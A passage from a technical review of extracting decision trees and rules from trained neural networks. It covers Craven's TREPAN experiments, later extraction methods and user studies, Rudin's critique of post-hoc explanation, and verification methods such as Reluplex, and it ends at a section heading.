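Craven chose these tasks because networks did better on them than the two tree-learning programs. The choice is reasonable, since higher accuracy is his reason for starting from a network, but we can't learn from the results how common such tasks are. It also favored TREPAN, because a tree that closely matches a more accurate classifier will usually be more accurate too. However, Löfström and Johansson note that in many other studies, the extracted model was also more accurate than a readable model learned directly from the data.

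*Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* presents a more favourable selection of Craven and Shavlik's thesis results. Its table leaves out NETtalk, voting and every result for ID2-of-3+, so TREPAN beats C4.5, the only competitor included, on all five tasks shown.

The thesis also compares TREPAN with MofN-sws, Craven's extension of Towell and Shavlik's unit-by-unit algorithm for extracting M-of-N rules. On a new set of networks, TREPAN's fidelity was 92.1% on NETtalk and 91.7% on promoters, against 91.5% and 89.3% for MofN-sws. Only the difference on promoters was significant. The methods differed more in the length of their output. On NETtalk, the rules from MofN-sws contained 662 conditions on average, compared with 72 for TREPAN's trees. Craven did not run validity interval analysis on any of these networks.

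### Two networks built by other researchers

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks whose developers had no plans to extract rules from them. Weigend and colleagues had trained one to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. Their training procedure kept 20 of the original 69 features. The network's main output is a real number, the next day's expected change in the rate relative to its recent volatility. TREPAN needs classes, so Craven had it describe only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall.

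The test covered the last 216 days of the data, which end in January 1994. The network predicted the direction correctly on 61.6% of these days, TREPAN's tree on 60.6%, ID2-of-3+ on 59.3% and C4.5 on 52.8%. C4.5 did no better than naively predicting that the rate will move in the same direction as the day before. The network was right on 133 days, TREPAN's tree on 131 and ID2-of-3+ on 128. None of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level. The abstract of *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article about the same experiment, describes the tree as equal to the network in predictive accuracy. The figures are consistent with this, but 216 days are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

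The tree's fidelity was only about 80%, so it disagreed with the network on about 43 days. The network was right on only two more of those days than the tree was. TREPAN's first test brought fidelity close to 80%, and further tests added little.

Craven argues that the tree nevertheless captured the overall structure of the network's solution. He calculated the profit from trading on each method's predictions, and the tree's profits closely followed the network's over the whole period. Both ended about ten percentage points ahead of the best tree learned directly from the data. He suggests that the network's predictions cluster around zero, where a tiny change turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall, and that the tree mostly differs from the network there. This is plausible, but the profits are only indirect evidence for it, because profit depends on how far the exchange rate moved,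 not on how large a move the network predicted. Similar profits could arise if the tree and the network disagreed about some strong predictions and the resulting gains and losses cancelled out.

The elevator experiment provides better evidence for this kind of explanation. Crites and Barto had trained a network to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, where it outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from a measure of how well its actions turn out, here based on passengers' waiting times. The network estimates the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing past it, and selects the action with the higher value.

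TREPAN learned a tree with only four tests from 16,623 of the network's decisions, recorded during 30 simulated hours in which all passengers travelled down. The tree matched 89.4% of the network's decisions in new downward traffic. It matched 90.8% when some passengers also travelled up, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic, so its fidelity did not fall under traffic patterns missing from TREPAN's training data.

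Craven then plotted the network's estimated values for the two actions in a sample of decisions. The tree and the network disagreed mostly where the values were almost equal, and they nearly always agreed where one action was clearly better. He suggested adding a third class, "either", so that a tree could show which decisions have almost equal values.

A fidelity of 90% is hard to judge here because Craven does not report how often the network stops. If it rarely does, a tree that always continued would also score well. Only one of the five leaves in the extracted tree predicts "stop". Craven also does not report letting the tree control the elevators. All the test situations arose while the network was in control, and a tree that made different decisions would encounter different situations.

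### Removing one part at a time

Craven removed or simplified parts of TREPAN one at a time to find out which ones matter, measuring fidelity on the six classification tasks as the trees grew to 31 tests.

| Change to TREPAN | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Single-feature tests only | lower on most tasks for the same number of tests |
| One instance model for the whole tree | almost none |
| All combinations of values equally likely | clearly lower on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults |
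| No made-up inputs | lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters; higher on telephone faults |
| Growing the tree one full level at a time | almost none |

M-of-N tests helped most on promoters, where trees with a single M-of-N test matched the networks better than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Craven points out that this comparison is not entirely fair, because one M-of-N test can be as complicated as many single-feature tests.

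Best-first growth made little difference because lopsided trees had no real advantage on these tasks. However, growing a tree one full level at a time produces only trees with 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests.

The version without made-up inputs is a useful baseline because it only relabels the training examples with the network's answers and grows a tree from them. On heart disease and promoters, its larger trees were often less faithful than its smaller ones, which suggests that it was fitting chance patterns in a few hundred examples. On protein coding, with 20,000 examples, it did about as well as the full algorithm. Data set size does not fully explain when the made-up inputs help, since they made little difference on voting, which has only 435 examples, but helped on NETtalk, which has 5,438.

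Craven ran similar experiments on ID2-of-3+, which uses the same search for M-of-N tests as TREPAN. Without the chi-squared check on enlarged tests, its trees contained more conditions on all six tasks, and accuracy fell significantly on NETtalk and voting. When the beam search kept only the best test instead of the best two, accuracy never fell significantly, and on telephone faults it rose significantly, from 60.4% to 62.4%.

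#### The telephone task

On the telephone-fault task, removing the made-up inputs raised TREPAN's fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. About 2,400 of the task's 2,686 examples are available for training in each round, so roughly three quarters of the 10,000 inputs at the first node are made up.

Craven attributes this to the instance model, which treats the features as independent although many depend on one another in known ways. TREPAN therefore uses some of its tests on unrealistic telephone lines, much as it might on the pregnant men in the earlier example. Consistent with this explanation, fidelity was far lower still when TREPAN made every combination of values equally likely, which ignores even how common each reading is.

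Dependence between features can't be the only cause, though. Neighbouring letters in English words also depend strongly on each other, as do the votes of members of the same party, but made-up inputs raised fidelity on NETtalk and did no clear harm on voting. The classifier's behaviour on the unrealistic inputs also seems to matter, because they do little damage if it responds to them much as it does to real ones.

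Craven did not test his explanation with a better instance model, though he proposed one, a Bayesian network, which represents dependencies between features explicitly. Later researchers developed other ways to generate more realistic queries. A simpler precaution is to grow one tree with generated inputs and one without, then keep whichever matches the network better on real cases held back from both.

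### Tree size as a measure of readability

Craven and Shavlik concede in the conference paper that comprehensibility is hard to measure, and use tree size instead. They count both the tests in a tree and the conditions in those tests. An M-of-N test counts as one test and N conditions, while a single-feature test counts as one of each. The next table gives the average sizes from the thesis. C4.5 has one column because its two counts are the same.

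| Task | C4.5 tests | ID2-of-3+ tests | ID2-of-3+ conditions | TREPAN tests | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 153.3 | 63.3 | 344.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 | 37.2 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 | 137.0 | 258.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0 | 475.5 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

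(One table in the thesis gives 109.9 conditions for ID2-of-3+ on telephone faults. That can't be right for trees with 215 tests, and a later table has 475.5.)

Craven concludes from these figures that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as those of the conventional programs. TREPAN's trees had fewer conditions than C4.5's on three tasks and more on the other three. The worst case was promoters, where they had fifteen times as many conditions as C4.5's trees and were not significantly more accurate. The thesis settings also increased the number of conditions in the promoter trees from 23.8 in the conference paper to 105.5, while fidelity rose from 85.7% to 89.1%.

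The ranking can also depend on how one counts conditions. When Craven converted TREPAN's promoter trees into separate rules to compare them with MofN-sws, the rules contained 218 conditions on average, against 120 for MofN-sws. In the original trees, TREPAN's total was also 120. The converted count is higher because each rule repeats the tests on its path, including the long test at the top of the tree.

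Craven and Shavlik did not test whether people could understand the trees. Craven cites psychological research showing that people prefer simple concepts, and claims only that simpler descriptions are better if everything else is equal. That assumption is sensible for comparing two trees of the same kind, but the experiments needed to compare a tree of single-feature tests with one that has fewer but longer M-of-N tests, and there it offers little help.

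The tree that Craven prints for protein coding is easier to apply than to understand. Its two tests list 41 conditions, each requiring a particular codon (three letters of DNA) to be present or absent. The tree predicts "coding" if a sequence meets at least 11 of the 13 conditions in one test and fewer than 14 of the 28 in the other. Someone can apply it by counting, but writing out the 14-of-28 test in full takes 40,116,600 conjunctions.

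The 13 conditions include the absence of taa, tag and tga, the three codons that end a protein. A biologist would expect the presence of any of them to be strong evidence against a coding region. But a sequence can fail two of the 13 conditions and still pass, so it may contain two of these codons and be classified as coding. The M-of-N form gives every condition equal weight, so these three codons count no more than ccc or any other codon on the list. The tree doesn't show whether the network also weights them equally.

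The first test in the heart disease tree predicts "okay" for a patient who meets at least four of ten conditions. One of these is a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl, which few doctors would count in a patient's favour. It could reflect a real pattern in the data or the network, or an accident of the search. Either way, it adds one condition to the tree's size, as any other condition would. Later studies did ask people to use extracted trees, which is the only way to find out how much such conditions matter.

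### The limitations Craven states

Craven names three main limitations of TREPAN, one of which is that it cannot describe real-valued predictions. In the exchange-rate and elevator experiments, he had to reduce the network's outputs to two classes, and most of the disagreements he could examine in the elevator experiment were at the boundary between those classes. He proposes extending TREPAN to regression trees, which have a numerical function at each leaf instead of a class.

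TREPAN also sometimes fails to find a tree that is both short and faithful. On promoters and telephone faults, letting the trees grow larger hardly raised their fidelity. Craven suggests that decision trees are poorly suited to the promoter networks, which give significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence.

The network sizes he reports support this. With one input for each of the four possible bases at each position, the sizes imply that four of the ten promoter networks had no hidden units. Each of those was a single weighted sum, like the five-input unit but with 228 inputs. Such a function is easy to write as a list of weights, but a tree may need a great many tests to reproduce it. Hidden units were therefore not the only source of difficulty on this task. Craven recommends trying other forms of description, such as decision lists (ordered sequences of if-then rules).

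The remaining limitation is that learning theory gives no strong guarantees about the computation needed for a given fidelity. The experiments show that TREPAN often did well within 31 tests, but they provide no way to predict whether it will do so for a new network.

In *Rule Extraction*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) judged that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have after nearly a decade of active research. They thought it still could if researchers turned to several commonly overlooked issues.

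## 1998 to 2026: later tree extraction and the objections to it

Most of TREPAN's successors still grow a tree from inputs that the network has classified. They change where the inputs come from, which tests the tree may contain, or what its leaves hold.

Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, separated querying the network from growing the tree. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates its best candidates, queries the network to find prototypes of the classes. A selection step keeps some of these, and a standard program such as ID3 or C5.0 grows a tree from them. This works with any tree learner, but unlike TREPAN, the learner cannot obtain more inputs when too few reach a node.

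ExTree, an algorithm by Dancey, McLean and Bandar, replaced M-of-N tests with ordinary splits on one feature. Each test is easier to read, but the tree may need many more of them. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007) later put a logistic regression at each leaf instead of a class, in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*. A logistic regression computes the same kind of function as a single logistic unit, so a tree with one leaf could reproduce the five-input unit, or one of Craven's promoter networks without hidden units. The reader would then have to interpret a list of weights again.

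Craven had named real-valued predictions as a gap in TREPAN, and *X-TREPAN* (2015) extends the algorithm to regression and multiclass problems. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes a variant that removes unimportant inputs from the network before extraction, to get fewer rules. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) changes how the network is trained, adding a penalty that favours class boundaries a small tree can approximate. This method doesn't meet Craven's requirement of generality, and it doesn't help with networks that are already trained.

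*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (Junqué de Fortuny and Martens, 2015) chooses queries more selectively, generating inputs around the training examples on which the model is least confident. These usually lie near the boundary between classes. On 25 data sets, the rules and trees extracted from networks, support vector machines and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) were significantly more accurate and faithful than those of traditional rule learners. The method needs the model's confidence as well as its predicted class. Queries near the boundary should reduce disagreements there between the extracted rules and the model, but these may be the disagreements that matter least, as in Craven's elevator experiment.

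### Sampling from a mixture

TREPAN's instance model treats features as independent. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, replaced it with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data. Each component has its own mean and width for every feature. Features are independent within a component, but a mixture of several components can represent correlated features.

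Suppose half the patients belong to a component with a mean age of 30 and a mean blood pressure of 115, and the rest to one with means of 70 and 145. Ages in both have a standard deviation of 10. At a node for patients over 50, the program reweights the components by the share of each that passes the test, which is 2.3% for the younger component and 97.7% for the older. Nearly all the made-up patients at the node then have blood pressures from the older component. TREPAN's global model would still give half of them pressures from the younger component, unless a local model replaced it.

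Like TREPAN, the program draws only inputs that satisfy the constraints on the path to a node. An earlier method, Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If only 1% of inputs reach a node, it discards about 99 of every 100 draws.

The trees use single-feature thresholds. If a share r of all inputs reaches a node and p(y) is the share of those in class y, the node's weighted Gini impurity is

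H = r · (1 − Σ p(y)²).

The gain from a split is the node's H minus the H of its two children. Bastani and colleagues always expand the leaf whose best split has the highest gain, whereas TREPAN ranks leaves by their current disagreement with the network.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Call T* the exact greedy tree, meaning the tree this procedure would grow if it knew every share exactly. The theorem states that for any ε and δ above 0, there is a number of samples n per node such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree and T* agree on at least 1 − ε of inputs from the mixture. The proof shows that each node's feature and threshold approach those in T*, so the share of inputs that take a wrong path shrinks to zero. It assumes that the distribution has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded region, that the best split and the best label are never tied,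 and that the trees have every node down to a fixed depth. (The workshop version prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would guarantee that the two trees almost always differ.)

The guarantee concerns T*, not the model, and T* can describe the model poorly. For example, suppose a network assigns an input to the class when exactly one of x1 and x2 is above 0.5. Suppose also that x1 is above 0.5 half the time and x2 is above 0.5 51% of the time, independently. The best first split is x1 at 0.5, and a tree with only that test agrees with the network on 51% of inputs. Taking more samples makes the program more likely to return this tree. A second level of tests would give perfect agreement, but the theorem doesn't show how large a tree a given network needs.

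The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In the example, the share of inputs in the class differs by only two percentage points between the branches. The standard error of that difference is about 1/√n, so the difference reaches two standard errors at 10,000 samples. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 samples for their medical example and 200 for a control problem.

To measure how much the trees vary, they also extracted ten trees from one random forest for predicting diabetes and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. On average, two trees matched at 52% of nodes with 2,000 samples and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for born-again trees.

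On all twelve additional problems, the new trees matched their models better than CART trees grown from the relabelled training examples did. For classification, the measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive answers that match the model with the share of the model's positives that the tree finds. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.082. The largest was on a data set of 97 patients, where made-up inputs could add the most information.

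The workshop paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) shows that two trees can match a model's choices almost equally often and still perform very differently. The model was a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The extracted tree matched the policy's action on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree's estimated reward was 190.0 and the CART tree's was 35.6, compared with 200 for the policy. Craven's elevator experiment lacked such a test. The same concern motivated VIPER, a later method for turning policies into trees.

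### Testing the trees on readers

In the 1990s, researchers used tree size as a stand-in for readability. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about a 31-node tree and a shorter rule list, both describing the diabetes forest. The students were significantly more accurate with the tree. One question required them to see that only part of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, and 91% answered it correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list. The list was apparently harder to use because each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. On the cart problem, the difference between a tree and a set of rules was not significant.

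Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed which features TREPAN prefers. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. The idea is that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones. The algorithm multiplies a feature's information gain by

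log(number of concepts the feature's concept covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology).

In a small example with 13 concepts, "Entity" covers 12 and "LoanApplicant" covers 2, so the information gains of tests linked to them are multiplied by 0.97 and 0.27. A test linked to "LoanApplicant" would therefore need about 3.6 times the information gain of one linked to "Entity" to be chosen over it. A feature that the ontology leaves out gets a gain of zero, so the tree can never use it.

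The study used two networks, one for heart disease and one for loan decisions. The researchers extracted small, medium and large trees from each network, with and without the ontology, for a total of twelve. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 had a PhD. Each participant saw trees from one field. They classified a case with the tree, judged statements about which features mattered, compared pairs of trees, and looked for an action that would change a decision.

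| Task | Measure | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classify a case | mean time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | correct | 78% | 90% |
| Judge a statement | mean time | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action | correct | 49% | 67% |
| Find an action | mean time | 117 s | 58 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants were also slower and less accurate with more complex trees, which gives some support to the long-standing practice of counting nodes. But the ontology helped even after the analysis accounted for complexity, and the two kinds of tree were almost equally complex. The choice of features therefore matters too, as the odd blood-sugar condition in Craven's heart disease tree suggests.

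The significance levels probably overstate how well the result would carry over to other trees. The statistical models allowed for differences between participants, but the comparison used only six pairs of trees, so one confusing tree could have a large effect. Answers were also scored against the tree, not the network. A participant who said that education has no effect on a loan decision could be right about the tree but wrong about the network.

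*Concept Tree* (2019) addresses a related complaint, that one TREPAN node can combine variables that an expert would never group together. It builds each test from a group of related variables, and the groups are chosen by experts or by correlation. On US economic data its fidelity and accuracy matched TREPAN's, but Confalonieri and colleagues point out that nobody tested the claimed gain in readability on users. Neither of the two user studies compared M-of-N tests with single-feature tests, so it is still unclear how much harder M-of-N tests are to understand.

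### Inputs that no real case resembles

Craven thought TREPAN had wasted tests on unrealistic telephone lines, and the same can happen whenever made-up inputs combine values that never occur together. The best evidence comes from criticism of permutation importance, a different technique that shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019) object in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling forces the model to extrapolate, and they too give the example of pregnant men.

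In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features have equal weights, but x1 and x2 are strongly correlated, with a parameter of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks both made x1 and x2 look more important than the other three, and often more important than a feature with a larger weight. Hooker and Mentch then trained 100 networks on simpler correlated data. The networks' predictions varied much more in regions with no data nearby, so a network's prediction for an impossible input, such as a pregnant man, depends partly on chance in its training.

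How much correlation distorts importance scores depends on the model as well as the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) returns to this kind of simulation and finds that correlation inflates a random forest's scores, while a neural network's scores stay close to what they are when the features are independent.

Unrealistic inputs can distort the fidelity score too. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026), a study of copying one model into another, measures agreement on inputs spread uniformly over a region but accuracy on real test cases. If real cases filled only 5% of such a region, a copy could disagree with the original on every real case and still score 95% for agreement.

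A better instance model, such as a mixture, reduces the problem, and using unlabeled real cases avoids it. Hooker and Mentch recommend distillation, which fits a simpler model to the original model's predictions, as an alternative to permutation. So their criticism applies more to the choice of inputs than to extraction.

Looking beyond familiar inputs can also be useful. The tree for the cart policy showed that its actions depended on the cart's position along the track, which should make no difference. Bastani and colleagues think this happened because every simulation began from a similar position, and they warn that the policy may fail from other starting points. This flaw would matter less to someone who kept to the usual states than to someone who planned to start the cart elsewhere.

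### Rudin's case for starting with a readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the whole approach for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A user who doesn't know which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, or the model. Anyone looking for errors must also check two models instead of one. Rudin recommends building a readable model from the start.

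Craven's main reason for extraction was that networks sometimes predict better than readable models. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data, and this improved predictions significantly. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate.

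Confalonieri and colleagues' data sets seem to be counterexamples, since their network was more accurate than C4.5 on heart disease (94.7% against 82.0%) and on loans (86.0% against 80.5%). But C4.5 dates from 1993, and Rudin specifically objects to comparing old tree programs with modern networks. A fairer test would use programs that search for the best tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that such programs could also extract trees if given the model's outputs in place of the true classes.

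Even where the network predicts better, the extracted tree may not keep that advantage. TREPAN's trees kept only about a third of the network's lead over C4.5 on both data sets. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, reports a more extreme result for networks that predict numbers, where some simple models matched a network closely but predicted the true values less well than linear models trained directly on the data. Fidelity is therefore the wrong score to maximise when the aim is a readable predictor.

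The better reply to Rudin is that people often cannot replace a model already in use, as a defendant cannot replace COMPAS with three rules. Rudin thinks only policy can stop companies' profits from secret models being an obstacle, and until it does, outsiders may have only the model's answers to work with. Extraction can also help developers find mistakes, and an imperfect tree may be enough for that. Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately included the time until it returned as a feature, which reveals the answer. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the top of six.

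The 90% argument also assumes that users can't tell where a tree fails. Users who can still run the model can compare its answer with the tree's for any case. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, treats the fidelity at each leaf of an extracted tree as a measure of confidence. A tree with 90% fidelity overall might have 99% fidelity on leaves that hold 80% of cases and 54% on the other leaves. Users could rely on the high-fidelity leaves and ignore the others.

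Perfect fidelity is possible for some models. Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn any random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer for every input, though that tree may still be large. Rudin would presumably respond that the tree can then replace the forest.

### Same answers, different reasons

Two models can give the same answers while using different features. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an extracted rule could predict arrests from race and match the model well, although the model never uses race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin argues that this did not show which features COMPAS uses.

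The loan trees have the same problem. The ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could use neither, and its small tree tests gender first. TREPAN could use all three. Yet average fidelity was 92.75% for TREPAN and 92.64% for Trepan Reloaded. The two trees might lead to different advice for a rejected applicant, and the difference in fidelity is almost no reason to prefer one.

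The obvious remedy conflicts with the advice to avoid unrealistic inputs. Suppose fever and a fast pulse always occur together in a hospital's records, and a network's output depends only on fever. A tree that tests pulse instead will agree with the network on every patient. Only an input with one symptom but not the other can reveal the difference, and no real patient has that combination. An extractor that uses only realistic inputs will describe what the network does with actual patients but may misidentify which symptom the network uses. Identifying that symptom requires querying unrealistic inputs, on which the network's behaviour may be an accident of training.

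An extracted tree can suggest which features to investigate. In seven of ten trees extracted from forests that predict students' grades, gender appeared at the fourth or fifth level. Bastani and colleagues then compared the forests' average predictions for male and female students. The difference averaged 0.49 points out of 20 for forests whose trees tested gender and 0.25 for the others. This comparison is useful, but male and female students may also differ in other features. Changing only the recorded gender and running the forest again would isolate gender's effect on the predictions.

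Language models present the same problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one, and finds that neither matching predictions nor similar internal mechanisms imply that the two models' outputs depend on the same parts of the input. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a name that suits pedagogical extraction well.

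### Images, text and language models as extractors

All the trees so far test named features, which images don't have. A test on the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a reader. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) extracts concepts from an image network's hidden activations, then grows a shallow tree that tests for them. In an experiment with people, the trees were more interpretable than linear explanations built from the same kind of concepts. But the method needs access to the hidden layers, so it isn't strictly pedagogical, and a badly chosen concept can mislead readers even if the tree matches the network.

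Researchers must also choose a list of features before a tree can test text. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* applies TREPAC to BERT-based language models to study gender bias. A tree extracted this way describes a model only in terms of the chosen features.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical models and built an approximation of each, which did not have to be a tree. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculation tool. The approximations had to match the predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome), which is harder than matching a class. The language model's average error was 0.126, compared with 0.186 for the analyst it was compared against, and its error was lower on 29 of the 32 models.

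Neural networks were the hardest to approximate, with an average error of 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be harder. They also gave the language model the weights of two of the networks. Its approximations then explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them.

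## 1999 to 2026: from interval tests to neural network verification

Both of Thrun's search strategies propose a box of inputs and then test it. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, instead starts with the outputs that lead to a class and works back to the inputs that produce them. Maire calls this inversion the core problem of rule extraction.

The method passes polyhedra backwards through the network. A polyhedron is a region with flat sides, each given by one linear inequality. Going back through a layer of weighted sums only requires substituting the sums into the inequalities. In the earlier three-hidden-unit network whose output is always 2, the condition y ≥ 3 becomes h1 + h2 + 2·h3 ≥ 3 for the hidden units, and then 2 ≥ 3 for the inputs. No input satisfies that, so the output is always below 3, which Thrun's method could not prove using boxes.

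Squashing functions bend the flat sides, so a single polyhedron no longer fits the region exactly. Maire therefore propagates unions of polyhedra, which can bring the fidelity of the rules as close to 100% as the user wants. This probably requires many polyhedra. If four straight segments approximate the curve of each of five hidden units, there are up to 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of segments, each with its own polyhedron. Rules that describe regions with slanted sides are also harder to read than rules that describe boxes.

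Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, kept the boxes and used Gallant's forward calculation, but grew the boxes differently. Their program starts from one input and sets a target interval for each output unit: 0.5 to 1 for the class that the network assigns to this input, and 0 to 0.5 for every other class. It then measures how far the ends of the output intervals are from the ends of the targets:

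E = ¼ Σ [(target high − output high)² + (target low − output low)²]

Gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights, here adjusts the two ends of each input interval to reduce E, expanding the starting point into a box. If the final output intervals lie inside the targets, every input in the box belongs to the class, for the same reason that Gallant's test is sound. The method requires no linear programming. Palade, Neagu and Puscasu also combined intervals with network inversion in *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*.

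The computation required by the 2003 method grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because the program scans a grid for uncovered points. If every input runs from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.2 gives 46,656 grid points for six inputs and about 3.7 quadrillion for twenty. The experiments used at most six inputs. But the interval calculation doesn't need the grid, and in one further test the researchers drew random starting points instead, as Thrun had done.

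The paper's abstract highlights the best individual networks, such as one completely covered by 64 rules. The average rule set is much harder to read. On the first MONK's problem, the finer of two grids produced an average of 47,211 rules per network, which covered 81% of the input space, even though the problem has only 432 distinct inputs and Thrun reported recovering a compact description of it. On a liver disorder data set, the finer grid tripled the number of rules but lowered coverage from 93% to 85%, although its additional starting points should have increased coverage.

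### Properties stated in advance

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used verification instead of rule extraction. The user states beforehand what the network must do, and a program tries to prove that the network does it or find an exception.

Their example was again a robot arm. A network with three hidden logistic units predicted one coordinate of the tip of a PUMA 500 arm from its six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, the coordinate was between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They wanted to know whether the network's prediction could leave that range.

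The program replaces the logistic curve with a staircase of boxes, each p wide and p/4 high. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so the curve always stays inside the boxes. A solver then searches for values within the boxes that would put the output out of range. If there are none, the real network is safe too. If the solver finds some, the program runs the real network on the corresponding input. If the real output is also out of range, the exception is genuine. If not, it was a false alarm, and the program makes the boxes slightly smaller and tries again. Thrun's method made no such second attempt when it failed to prove a rule.

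The network's typical error on unseen examples was 2.4 centimetres, and its largest was 12.3 centimetres. The program found joint angles for which the predicted coordinate was more than 55 centimetres from zero, a larger error than ordinary testing had revealed. It also proved that the prediction is never more than 57.5 centimetres from zero.

The solver took much longer at higher precision. For one easy property, it took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The program therefore starts with large boxes and shrinks them only when necessary.

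Pulina and Tacchella found that false alarms were useful training data. They added one to the training set, labelled with the correct coordinate from a simulator, and trained a new network. After a second round, they could prove a range of ±0.355 metres, almost the range they wanted. Adding a random example in the second round instead gave ranges between ±0.40 and ±0.56. They had no theoretical explanation for the difference, and noted that retraining on an extra example sometimes made a previously provable range unprovable.

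### Networks made of straight pieces

Most later verification work concerns a different kind of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z) from its weighted sum z. The unit is active and outputs z when z is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the whole network linear, so a single linear program covering all the layers gives an exact answer. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n units can require 2ⁿ linear programs, one for each combination of states. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs.

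*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these combinations by postponing the decision about each unit. The algorithm gives every ReLU two variables, one for its sum and one for its output. It first uses the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, to look for values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the requirement that output = max(0, sum). It then repairs units that violate this requirement, one by one. If the same unit needs five repairs, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

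As it runs, it tightens the bounds on each variable. A unit whose sum cannot be negative must be active, so it never needs to be split. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split only about 10% of the units.

Like Thrun, Katz and colleagues assume that the rule has an exception and look for a contradiction. But given enough time, Reluplex always finds either a contradiction or an actual exception, so it is complete as well as sound. The program's use of ordinary rounded arithmetic qualifies this claim. It monitored the accumulated error, but they listed stronger guarantees as future work.

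#### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an exception is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. One run of the network checks a proposed exception, but finding one is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Consider the clause "a or not b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

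is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A second expression, x − 2·max(0, x − ½), can keep the inputs from taking values in between, because for x from 0 to 1 it equals 0 only at the two ends. A network can compute one such output for every clause and every variable. Asking whether some input makes all the clause outputs 1 and all the variable outputs 0 is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true, which is the SAT problem.

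This result complements the earlier one that checking a set of extracted rules is co-NP-complete.

#### The collision-avoidance networks

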